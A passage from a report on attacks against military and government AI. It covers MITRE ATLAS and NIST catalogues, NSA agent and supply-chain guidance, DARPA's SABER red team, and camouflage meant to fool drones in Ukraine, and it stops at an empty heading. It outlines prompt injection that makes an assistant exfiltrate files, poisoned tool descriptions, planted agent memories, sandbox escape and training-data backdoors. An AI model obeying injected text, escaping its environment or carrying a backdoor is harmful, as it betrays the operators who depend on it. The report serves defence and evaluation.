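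*Claudini*'s methods need white-box access, which limits what an enemy can do with them. This may even favour defenders of closed models, because the developer has the parameters and the enemy doesn't. A ministry that rents a closed model depends on the developer to use that advantage. *Agent Hacks Agents* weakens this protection because its search needed no parameters. The search did depend on seeing the targets' responses, so an enemy would have to test attacks on a public version of the same agent.

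Developers can run such searches before they release a model, and *Claudini* argues that surviving one should be the minimum test for any new defence. There is still little evidence that developers ran these searches before release in 2026. The clearest example is OpenAI's attack-generating model, GPT-Red. OpenAI's reported failure rates fell between August and October, but they don't separate GPT-Red's contribution from other changes to the model. Mao and colleagues' tests of patches are more direct evidence that a search can help defenders, but they were part of an experiment, not a developer's release process.

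Even if both sides search equally well, the defender also has to repair the flaws it finds. Suppose a model has 50 flaws and each search has a 0.8 probability of finding each one. If the defender runs three independent searches, the probability of missing a given flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the defender would probably find all 50. But if only half of the repairs work, about 25 flaws remain, and an attacker who searches once would find about 20 of them. Assuming independence favours the defender, because a flaw that one search misses is often hard for the next to find.

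Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi made a similar point about ordinary software in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). He said AI has made weaknesses easy to find, while people still fix them at human speed. Flaws in a model's parameters are usually harder to fix than faulty code, so the gap between finding and fixing could be wider for AI systems. The 41-point reduction suggests that some agent flaws have simpler remedies, though a search of the patched version might find new flaws.

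AI agents therefore seem likely to speed up the discovery of attacks, but it does not yet follow that attackers will gain a lasting advantage. The risk is greatest for an organisation that downloads an open-weight model and leaves it unchanged for a year. Its enemies can run the same searches on the same parameters all year, using better agents as they come out.

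## 2020 to 2026: Governments catalogue attacks and issue guidance

Information about attacks on AI is scattered across research papers, company blogs and incident reports, which makes it hard for a ministry to know what to defend against. Since 2019, public bodies and their contractors have tried to collect this information in catalogues and turn it into advice.

### The Commission's warning

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in the 2019 defence authorisation act, and the Commission approved its final report in March 2021. It wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 (Defense One, 2021). NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a summary of one chapter of the report, warned that attacks on AI were already affecting commercial systems. It said that, with rare exceptions, protecting AI systems was an afterthought, and that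 only three of 28 organisations in a recent survey had the right tools to secure their machine learning. It also cited an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research funding went to security.

The evidence was thin. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported the survey and was also the main source on attacks against commercial systems. Even if Microsoft had picked the 28 organisations at random, the true share without the right tools could have been from about 72 to 98 percent. Most of the 28 were businesses, so the survey was only indirect evidence of how ready armed forces were.

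Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* later made these figures sound stronger. It gave the result as 89 percent of organisations without mentioning that this meant 25 out of 28. Microsoft had also quoted a forecast that 30 percent of cyberattacks on AI would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. Eidson reported this as 30 percent of all cyberattacks.

The warning was still sound, because researchers had broken nearly every defence they tested over the previous four years and few organisations outside research had begun to prepare. The Commission recommended that every agency use a common framework to work out how an enemy could attack its important AI systems, and that the government create dedicated red teams. Because few people had the skills, it suggested that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies share those teams across projects. DARPA later began building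 a red team for battlefield AI.

### How ATLAS describes an attack

The Commission cited the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix as an example of such a framework. Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, had released it in October 2020 with contributions from 11 other organisations. Security analysts widely use MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, and MITRE gave the new matrix the same layout so that analysts wouldn't have to learn another system. In 2021 MITRE expanded the matrix and renamed it ATLAS.

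ATLAS divides an attack into tactics and techniques. A tactic is something the attacker needs to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or taking data out. A technique is a way of achieving it. A case study then describes a whole attack as a sequence of techniques. The hostile report in the analyst's queue, described earlier, could be entered like this:

| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
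| A hostile service reads the agency's website to learn which assistant it uses | Reconnaissance | Search Victim-Owned Websites |
| It rehearses on a similar model | AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model |
| The assistant reads the planted paragraph and obeys it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection |
| The assistant sends a file to an outside address | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

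Laying out an attack this way helps a defender see where to interrupt it. Nobody can reliably stop the third step, but the agency can block the fourth by not letting the assistant send files. The layout also suits attacks that mix old and new methods. Microsoft found that people attacking machine learning systems combined phishing and other familiar techniques with adversarial ones, and usually stole a model to evade it later.

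### How an entry gets in

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study. Case studies come from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, and MITRE's staff add new techniques when the existing ones don't cover what happened. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study called ShadowRay. Ray is software for running AI workloads across many machines, and one of its interfaces didn't check whether a user was allowed to submit jobs. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans left it out. Without needing any adversarial input, attackers used the interface for seven months to steal data and computing power, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion.

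Research on that batch of case studies led MITRE to add four techniques. In one, Publish Hallucinated Entities, an attacker notices that a language model keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist, then publishes a malicious package under that name.

Companies also contribute whole groups of entries. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first set of techniques aimed at agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists them in the release notes for September 2025, including planting false memories, altering an agent's configuration and stealing credentials from it. A vendor that studies agents for a living is well placed to find such attacks. It also profits if customers worry about them, so it helps that the same release gave each technique a maturity level:

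- Feasible: it has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realised: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A ministry with little time can use these levels to deal first with the attacks that enemies already use. But the levels depend on public information, so an attack that an intelligence service uses successfully in secret could stay at "feasible" for years.

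### ATLAS in 2026

The catalogue has grown quickly, especially since late 2025. The first row below comes from MITRE (2021), and the May 2026 row comes from a copy of MITRE's data file (MITRE, 2026). The February figures come from an online profile titled *MITRE Corporation*, and the last row comes from an undated page by EC-Council, a training company.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
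|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |
| Later in 2026 | 16 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | – | 35 | 57 |

MITRE added 35 techniques to its ATLAS catalogue in the eight months to May 2026, about as many as in the previous four years. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE moved to monthly releases and made it easier to submit material. Either change would raise the count even if attackers were not inventing techniques any faster.

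Most of the new entries concern agents. A second profile, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists AI Agent Clickbait among the January additions. In February, MITRE added Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host, which describes breaking out of an isolated environment into the computer that runs it. That month MITRE also analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the team mapped each incident step by step and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that the attackers relied on. Blocking a chokepoint should stop several attacks, at least until attackers find a way around it.

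MITRE also runs a scheme for sharing incident reports privately, which it announced in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an attack or accident, and MITRE then considers the reporter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports from others. A report covers the affected model or data, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone noticed the incident. MITRE compares the scheme to its public list of software vulnerabilities and to a programme in which airlines and regulators share safety data. The prospect of membership gives victims some reason to report, though a company may still choose not to report an embarrassing breach.

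### NIST's taxonomy

NIST based its taxonomy on the research literature and sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An analyst reconstructing an incident would probably use ATLAS, while a buyer writing a test requirement might prefer NIST's definitions.

NIST (2019) published the first draft of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in October of that year, a year before the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix appeared. NIST replaced it with a new draft in March 2023 and published the finished version in January 2024, warning that no foolproof protection existed, as SecurityWeek reported. The current edition dates from March 2025.

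NIST rewrote the part on generative AI between those two editions to reflect what it described as recent developments and the ways businesses were using the technology. The new edition has sections on agents and on test sets for measuring vulnerability. It also renames the chapter on attacks typed by the user from "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting", which separates jailbreaks more clearly from instructions hidden in a document. It drops the separate section on code hidden in model files, and the supply-chain chapter now concentrates on poisoned data and poisoned models, probably because NIST covers ordinary software flaws in other standards.

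The most practical change is an index that gives each attack a number. Evasion is NISTAML.022, for example, and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. In the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025), the taxonomy's lead author, explains that the numbers let people refer to an attack precisely and let companies build products that check compliance. A contract could then require tests against NISTAML.015, with less room for dispute over what that covers.

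The taxonomy goes out of date because new research appears so quickly. In the talk, Vassilev cited a July 2024 search that found more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021, or about nine a day. NIST says the taxonomy is maintained annually, but the first two editions came out 14 months apart, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The section on agents is only two paragraphs long and describes research on their security as still in its early stages. The second edition predates the agent attacks of 2026, so a buyer who relies on it alone would miss them.

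Some details are also out of date. In the 2025 talk, Vassilev said an attacker must poison about 0.001 percent of the training data. That autumn, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model by poisoning about a sixth of that share.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced an AI Security Center to bring together the agency's work on AI security. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the center would develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for national security agencies and defence companies. Its partners include industry, national laboratories, universities, other intelligence agencies and selected foreign governments.

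The NSA defines the centre's subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Learning the wrong thing corresponds roughly to poisoning, doing it to evasion and prompt injection, and revealing it to extraction. In remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing, Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, stressed protecting intellectual property as well as defending models.

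A presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. For now the order applies the new term to the same technology. By November the NSA's own page for the centre was headed *Super Intelligence Security Center*. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes a broader reorganisation of the agency, due to start in October, that would create several mission centres, including one for AI, and reach full capacity in January 2027. It isn't clear how the security centre will fit into it.

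### What the guidance recommends

In November 2023, the NSA joined Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others in publishing *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The NSA's AI Security Center began its own guidance series in April 2024.

That first document, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, is for organisations that run AI built by somebody else, as most defence ministries do. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* lists its advice. The buyer should require a threat model from the developer, protect the model's parameters, log inputs and outputs, and watch for frequent or repetitive queries, which can be a sign of model extraction or a black-box search. Outside specialists should try to break the system before it goes live. The buyer should repeat the full evaluation before using any new version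 of the model.

The last item matters most for keeping defences current, and it matches the advice of Athalye and colleagues on image defences. It is also expensive, because suppliers of commercial models release new versions every few months.

In May 2025 the centre issued guidance on data security, advising organisations to track where training data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect changes. The guidance also covered data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually becomes less like the data it was trained on. In December 2025 the NSA joined CISA and Australia's cyber security agency in advising on AI that controls industrial equipment.

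Guidance on supply chains followed in March 2026. According to TechInformed, it divides the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. It advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it, choose file formats that can't run hidden code, and ask suppliers for an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data sets and other parts of a system. Contracts should cover, among other things, audit rights and whether the supplier may train on the customer's data. The guidance refers readers to matching entries in two existing catalogues, the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS.

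The guidance recommends performance tests and digital fingerprints to protect models against hidden backdoors, but ordinary performance tests miss backdoors, and a fingerprint doesn't help if the supplier planted the backdoor. An AI bill of materials at least lets the buyer identify which systems to check when a model or data set is found to be bad.

Australia led the next document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which appeared on 30 April 2026 with the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain as co-signers. NSA (2026) lists five kinds of risk:

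- agents with more privileges than they need
- insecure design and configuration
- unexpected behaviour, including deception
- the many connections between agents and other systems
- actions that nobody can trace to a responsible person

The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, reassessing them as threats change and keeping people in charge. Staff have built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. Even a ten-minute review of each agent's privileges would take nearly 17,000 hours, about a year's work for eight people.

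In May 2026 the NSA followed with guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A model learns what a tool does by reading a description that the tool's supplier wrote, so a dishonest supplier can hide instructions in it. Anthropic had introduced the protocol in November 2024, and developers had connected a great many tools by the time the guidance came out.

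All of these documents are advice. Duties to follow such advice have to come from statutes, presidential orders or contracts.

### How long the response took

The table compares the dates for each class of attack. "Catalogue" means NIST's taxonomy, including its drafts, or MITRE's. "Guidance" means the first joint document from the NSA and its partners that deals with the attack, even briefly.

| Attack | First public demonstration | First catalogue entry | First joint guidance | Delay to catalogue | Delay to guidance |
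|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of neural networks | 2013 | October 2019 | November 2023 | about 6 years | about 10 years |
| Model extraction from commercial services | 2016 | October 2019 | November 2023 | about 3 years | about 7 years |
| Backdoors planted by poisoning neural networks | 2017 | October 2019, under poisoning | November 2023, under poisoning | about 2 years | about 6 years |
| Jailbreaks of public chatbots | late 2022 | November 2023 | November 2023, under prompt injection | about 1 year | about 1 year |
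| Prompt injection through retrieved data | February 2023 | November 2023 | November 2023 | 9 months | 9 months |
| Planted memories in agents | February 2023 | September 2025 | April 2026, under agents generally | about 2½ years | about 3 years |

The delays for the three oldest attacks mostly reflect how long it took anyone to start a catalogue. All three were added on the same day, so the attack that researchers had demonstrated first has the longest delay. Once the catalogues existed, new attacks on chatbots were added within about a year. This was a real improvement, though it was helped by the hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, some of whom posted jailbreaks online.

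The last row goes against the trend, but its delay depends on when a variation counts as a new attack. Greshake and colleagues had stored a malicious instruction in a test assistant's memory in their original work on indirect prompt injection, so anyone who considers this a form of prompt injection could date its catalogue entry to 2023. Starting from the 2004 attacks on spam filters would also lengthen the first delay to 15 years, and counting the machine learning principles that the NCSC published in August 2022 would shorten some of the guidance delays by about 15 months.

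More importantly, the table records when guidance was published, but not when a defence ministry read it, changed a system or tested the change. Guidance on prompt injection came within nine months, yet two years later Nasr and colleagues could still break most of the defences they tested. The table also leaves out attacks that nobody has made public, for which the delay hasn't ended.

### Britain and NATO

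Britain splits this work among several bodies. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the government and the public, and led the November 2023 guidelines with CISA. In December 2025 it warned that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was, and told developers to limit the damage instead.

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models and researches how to attack and defend them. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff took part in the 2025 poisoning experiment and the American agent-hijacking tests, and one of them helped write NIST's current taxonomy. This work gives Britain early knowledge of some new attacks, including attacks on models its armed forces might buy.

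The Laboratory for AI Security Research is the body most directly concerned with national security. The British government announced it in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial funding. It brings together GCHQ, the defence ministry's research laboratory, the AI Security Institute and universities including Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of its work has reached British military systems.

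Less is public about NATO. Its revised AI strategy, published in July 2024, calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, and in 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven. It does not appear to have published what attacks it tests against or how its systems perform. An alliance has good reasons to keep such results secret, but each of NATO's 32 members may assume that another has done the testing. The shared guidance reaches only some of them directly, since the agencies that signed the agent document belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Only the first three are in NATO.

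### Unreported attacks and untested defences

Catalogues built on voluntary reports contain only the attacks that somebody notices and chooses to disclose. If victims notice one attack in five and report a third of those, about 7 in every 100 reach the catalogue. Reports could rise because there are more attacks, because detection has improved or because victims are more willing to report, and readers can't tell which from the catalogue. Attacks that stop a system or steal money are likely to be recorded, but an evasion attack that hides a vehicle probably won't be, because it produces no alert. A report may also leave out details that others need, as when Binance did not name the AI tool that the thieves had used.

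Because of secrecy, public catalogues are likely to represent commercial chatbots and agents better than classified military sensors. A navy that found an enemy fooling its ship recogniser would have little reason to tell the public, because the report would reveal that the attack works and that the navy has noticed. The NSA promises that its advice draws on intelligence about real threats, but readers can't check how much it does. Anonymised sharing among trusted members is a sensible compromise, though a detailed account of an attack on an unusual military system may still identify the victim.

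The catalogues are weakest on defences. Colter and colleagues define an ATLAS mitigation as a concept or class of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding. Examples include guardrails, training a model to follow safety policies, and logging. This tells a defender what to consider, but products within a class such as guardrails stop very different shares of attacks. MITRE grades the evidence that each technique works, but the release notes that introduced those grades describe no equivalent for mitigations.

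A comparable record for defences would be easy to design. An entry for PIGuard, one of the prompt-injection filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, could list how often an adaptive attack still succeeded and how much ordinary work the filter blocked. It would also include the date and the model, because the result could become obsolete with time or a change of model. NIST comes closer to this than MITRE does. Vassilev and colleagues recommend judging accuracy and robustness together, and counting a defence as a clear improvement only if it improves one without reducing the other. But they publish no running list of defences that have withstood attacks.

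In the 2025 talk, Vassilev called scanning a model's weights meaningless, then recommended scanning downloaded models before use. The two statements are compatible if the recommended scan looks for malicious code in the file. But the first seems to conflict with some results from IARPA's TrojAI, where programs found backdoors by analysing the weights alone in some rounds and did little better than guessing in others. A buyer needs to know which kinds of model each method works on.

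Keeping such a list would take much more work than listing attacks, because a defence needs a new test whenever attackers improve or the model changes, while an attack stays in the catalogue after one success. MITRE has started on tools that could help. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that runs prompt-injection scenarios against an organisation's chatbot and lets the user swap in a different model, which would make it easier to repeat a test after an update. In May 2026 MITRE was still planning the public release, and someone would have to keep adding new attacks to the scenarios.

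## 2025 to 2026: Testing battlefield AI and the evidence of real attacks

In March 2025 DARPA stated that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", which left the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown". An earlier DARPA notice, carried by SAM Daily (2025), called the risks unknown. By then researchers had been fooling neural networks for more than a decade, DARPA had funded GARD, and RAND had filmed its patched Jeep in the desert.

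DARPA's doubt came from how the earlier tests were run. Researchers usually gave the attacker direct control of the model's input, and often of its parameters too. DARPA's call for proposals for a new programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the published results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a single technique, since glare, weather and distance mostly make a printed patch less effective, but it is less convincing for several techniques used together. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine them.

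### SABER's red team

SABER is a two-year programme to build a red team that can attack military AI under realistic conditions. The team draws on four kinds of technique:

- physical ones, such as printed patterns or projected light
- adversarial AI, meaning computed inputs, poisoning and the other attacks on models described so far
- cyber operations, to get into the computers that store data or run the model
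- electronic warfare, which uses radio waves or other emissions to disrupt sensors and links

DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an AI kill chain. A red team might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the model's parameters, use them to compute a pattern, and place the printed pattern on the vehicle's route. If the break-in works, this would overcome one of RAND's 2022 objections, that attackers rarely know enough about the model.

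SABER's rules require every attack to act through the AI. Attackers may steal parameters to prepare a better patch or corrupt a sensor's data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but they may not take over the steering directly. Without this rule, SABER could turn into an ordinary hacking exercise. However, a real enemy would take the easiest route, so the results will cover only part of the risk to these vehicles.

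The programme has two exercises:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Its task | Cross rough terrain to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, radar, laser ranging | Cameras, thermal imaging |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make more missions fail |
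| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Speed is easy to measure, but it's an imperfect guide to harm. An attack that makes the vehicle hesitate would score well, while one that sends it towards an ambush without slowing it might barely affect the score.

The call for proposals does not guarantee the red team passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model parameters. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) on the programme says the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", where the attacker presumably doesn't see the outputs. That comparison could be one of SABER's most useful results. RAND tried to measure the value of secrecy in 2022, but it used a small model that classified tiny photographs.

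SABER also covers the system that retrains the model. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who alters stored training data so that a vehicle performs badly in one kind of terrain but still does well on the test range. An enemy may not need to break in, because it can stage scenes for the vehicle's sensors to record and wait for the recordings to become training data. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected the sensors, links and data stores around it.

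### What the score measures

The hypothesis under test, as Bastian (2025), in a presentation of the same name, put it to prospective bidders, is that a red team with the newest techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. DARPA measures effectiveness as

1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from zero to one. The three θs here are weights that add up to one, although θ stood for a model's parameters earlier in this report. Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. The targets for the other three are 10, 20 and 40 percent above that baseline.

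Suppose the weights are equal, and in the first experiment a vehicle under attack keeps 80 percent of its speed, while time and cost are both 0.6. The score is 1 ÷ 0.667, or 1.5, so the final target is 2.1. The red team can reach it in very different ways:

| | P | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| More damaging attack | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| Faster and cheaper attack | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.1 |

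In the second row, the vehicle has lost three-quarters of its speed. In the third, it drives as well as it did at the start, and the only change is that the attackers have halved their time and costs. Cheaper attacks matter because enemies have limited budgets, and DARPA says it designed the measure to show such trade-offs. But a commander deciding whether to rely on the vehicle would need the three figures separately.

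Meeting the target would not quite confirm the hypothesis either, because by the ninth month the red team will have both new tools and eight months of experience with the same vehicle. To separate their effects, DARPA would need a second team with the same experience but only the old tools, and its published plans don't mention one.

### How the team is meant to stay current

Bastian wants the red team to take in new techniques continuously. Contractors and government laboratories develop or collect them, and an integration team builds them into a common toolkit. The red team then chooses which to use against the vehicle. Its results are used to update the written procedures and go back to the researchers, who have two or three months before the next experiment. Eventually Bastian wants an AI agent that reads a description of the target system and recommends techniques to try.

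This is a sensible answer to the problem that Athalye's and Tramèr's groups found, that a defence tested against older attacks may fail against newer ones. It is less certain to continue after the programme ends. According to Bastian's presentation, the Pentagon in 2025 lacked rules for certifying AI red teams, a testing ground for them, adequate tools, and procedures for using the tools. SABER should supply the last two. Its final two months are for packaging the work so that others can use it, and its partners include the Pentagon's operational test office, Cyber Command and the NSA. Unless one of them keeps paying people to add new attacks, the toolkit will become outdated.

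SABER also doesn't fix the weaknesses it finds. DARPA told bidders it was "not interested in defense", though the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. Language models are out of scope too, so the programme won't test GenAI.mil or the language model inside Maven.

### Contractors and timetable

Three contracts are public. BAE Systems received $3.9 million for a contract that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028 and drew 51 bids, according to HigherGov (2026). Lockheed Martin's contract is for $4.7 million and has the same award date, according to BidPulsar's page on the SABER award. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three total about $12.6 million, some 750 times less than the amount for uncrewed aircraft in the US defence budget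 for fiscal 2026.

If the programme began with BAE's contract, the ground vehicle exercise started in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. On that schedule, the first two experiments would have taken place by the end of August 2026, and the third would be due around the end of November. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish the most useful ones, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any paper.

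SABER's targets are systems that could be in service within one to three years of 2025, so some could be in use before the programme ends in January 2028. One bidder's question assumed that SABER's ground vehicle would come from RACER, another DARPA programme, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected this. In mid-October 2026 four RACER vehicles searched a range at Fort Knox as a team and engaged simulated threats, with a person approving each shot. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the testers consider the vehicles ready for deployment. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the Army must red-team such vehicles thoroughly before it deploys them at full scale.

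### Tyres, painted aircraft and striped trucks

The war in Ukraine offers the best public evidence of attempts to fool military image recognition. Each case needs evidence on three points: that someone altered the scene, that they did it to fool software, and that the software was fooled. Each point can be observed in photographs or records, claimed by someone in a position to know, or inferred by outsiders.

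In August 2023, a satellite photographed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare images from their sensors with stored images of targets. The timing fits, because Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which use infrared to find targets this way. But some observers thought the tyres might physically protect the aircraft against drones, and The War Zone accepted in an earlier article that they could have another purpose.

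According to The War Zone's headline, the US military "confirms" the explanation, but the remarks quoted in the article are more general. At a public discussion in 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her remarks support the idea that the trick can work, but she gave no case of a missile that missed because of it. A missile that matches images against a stored library may not use a learned model, in which case fooling it would be ordinary deception.

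Russia also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at its bases. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, thought they were probably meant to attract drones with simple cameras that look for aircraft shapes, as quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*. They didn't fool people. A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence told an interviewer that satellite images had shown the Russians painting them, Kyiv Post reported. At a base in Crimea, a Russian attack helicopter then parked on top of a painted fighter jet, according to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024). These reports don't show whether the paintings would have fooled a cheap drone with no operator.

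The most recent case is the closest to an evasion attack on AI. In mid-2026, while Ukrainian drones were hitting supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, Russian trucks began appearing with black and white stripes. Some of the drones are US-made Hornets, whose software may flag a target for an operator to select before the drone attacks by itself. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes two specialists who expect the stripes to work for a while. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that patterns missing from the training data would certainly affect the detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, but expected any one paint scheme to stop working soon.

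The stripes are cruder than an adversarial patch, since there is no sign that anyone computed them against a particular model. If they work, they do so by making a truck look unlike the trucks in the training set. They also do little against a human operator. Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, doubted that the paint would matter once a truck was in an operator's sights, and pointed out that someone using a thermal camera might not notice it.

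| Case | Altered scene | Intent to fool software | Effect on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers, 2023 | Observed | Inferred | Claimed in general terms by Moore |
| Painted aircraft, from 2023 | Observed | Inferred | None reported |
| Striped trucks, 2026 | Observed | Inferred | Inferred by specialists |

Nobody has published a measured effect for any of them. The effect for the trucks could be measured fairly simply by comparing how often the software flags striped and plain vehicles under similar conditions, but only Ukraine and its suppliers have the footage. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to go into details. His claim comes from one side in the war, though from people who would know. DARPA's 2025 statement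 therefore still holds for the public record: there have been attempts in operational settings, but no demonstrated success.

Military writing is weaker evidence than any of these. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, notes that Russia and China have both made clear that they intend to field military AI, but that doesn't show that they plan to attack an enemy's AI. Even a Chinese military article about countering an enemy's AI would be evidence only of interest, not of a working method or an attack.

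### How fast a model has to change

Moore's main concern was the time it takes to respond. Suppose the defender needs D days to retrain a model and get it into use, and the enemy changes its appearance again E days after that. The model is then up to date for a share of the time equal to

E / (D + E)

In Moore's example, retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, so the model is current less than 1 percent of the time. If the defender could retrain in a week and the enemy took a month to respond, the model would be current 81 percent of the time. Repainting a truck is quick, so the defender has more to gain from retraining faster than from hoping the enemy will respond more slowly.

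Moore wanted troops to be able to label new images and retrain a model themselves, without their own AI development team. Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of pictures of vehicles in the new paint, so images are a bottleneck. Fast retraining is also risky, because the enemy controls what its trucks look like and so has some control over the new training data. It could paint a few trucks in a pattern it doesn't plan to use again, or in one that also appears on civilian vehicles. De Cubber warns that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't learn to pick out school buses. Somebody has to check each update for such errors, which adds days to D.

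### False data with a sound model

Attacks on decision-support systems can be simpler still, since the attacker may only need to supply false documents. This changes only the input, as an evasion attack does, but an evasion attack makes the model misread a scene that a person would usually read correctly. With false documents, the model may read everything correctly, so neither making it more robust to altered inputs nor scanning it for backdoors helps.

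False corroboration is one way this could happen. Suppose one ship in 1,000 on a certain route carries illegal cargo. A system finds three reports accusing a particular ship, and such a report is ten times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds are

(1 : 999) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 : 999

or about 50 percent. But if one person wrote all three, they should count only once, which gives odds of 10 : 999, or about 1 percent. The attacker has turned a remote possibility into an even chance by posting the same story under three names. A language model may never calculate odds explicitly, but it can make the same mistake if it treats repetition as confirmation.

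Homeland Security Newswire points out that AI also makes it cheaper to produce false material, including synthetic images, forged documents and disinformation in bulk. The harm can spread to civilians who rely on the same data. Kunertova warns that flooding a system with noisy data can leave commanders less certain of what is happening, especially when they have little time to decide, so an attacker may not even need to make the system reach a particular false conclusion.

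Most of the remedies come from traditional intelligence work. The system can record where each claim first appeared and count copies as one source, and analysts can seek confirmation from a sensor that the suspected deceiver can't influence. For a ship, a recent photograph or a port inspection would be stronger evidence than a dozen more web pages. These checks take time, and saving time is largely why armed forces buy these systems.

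### The ship that US forces nearly boarded

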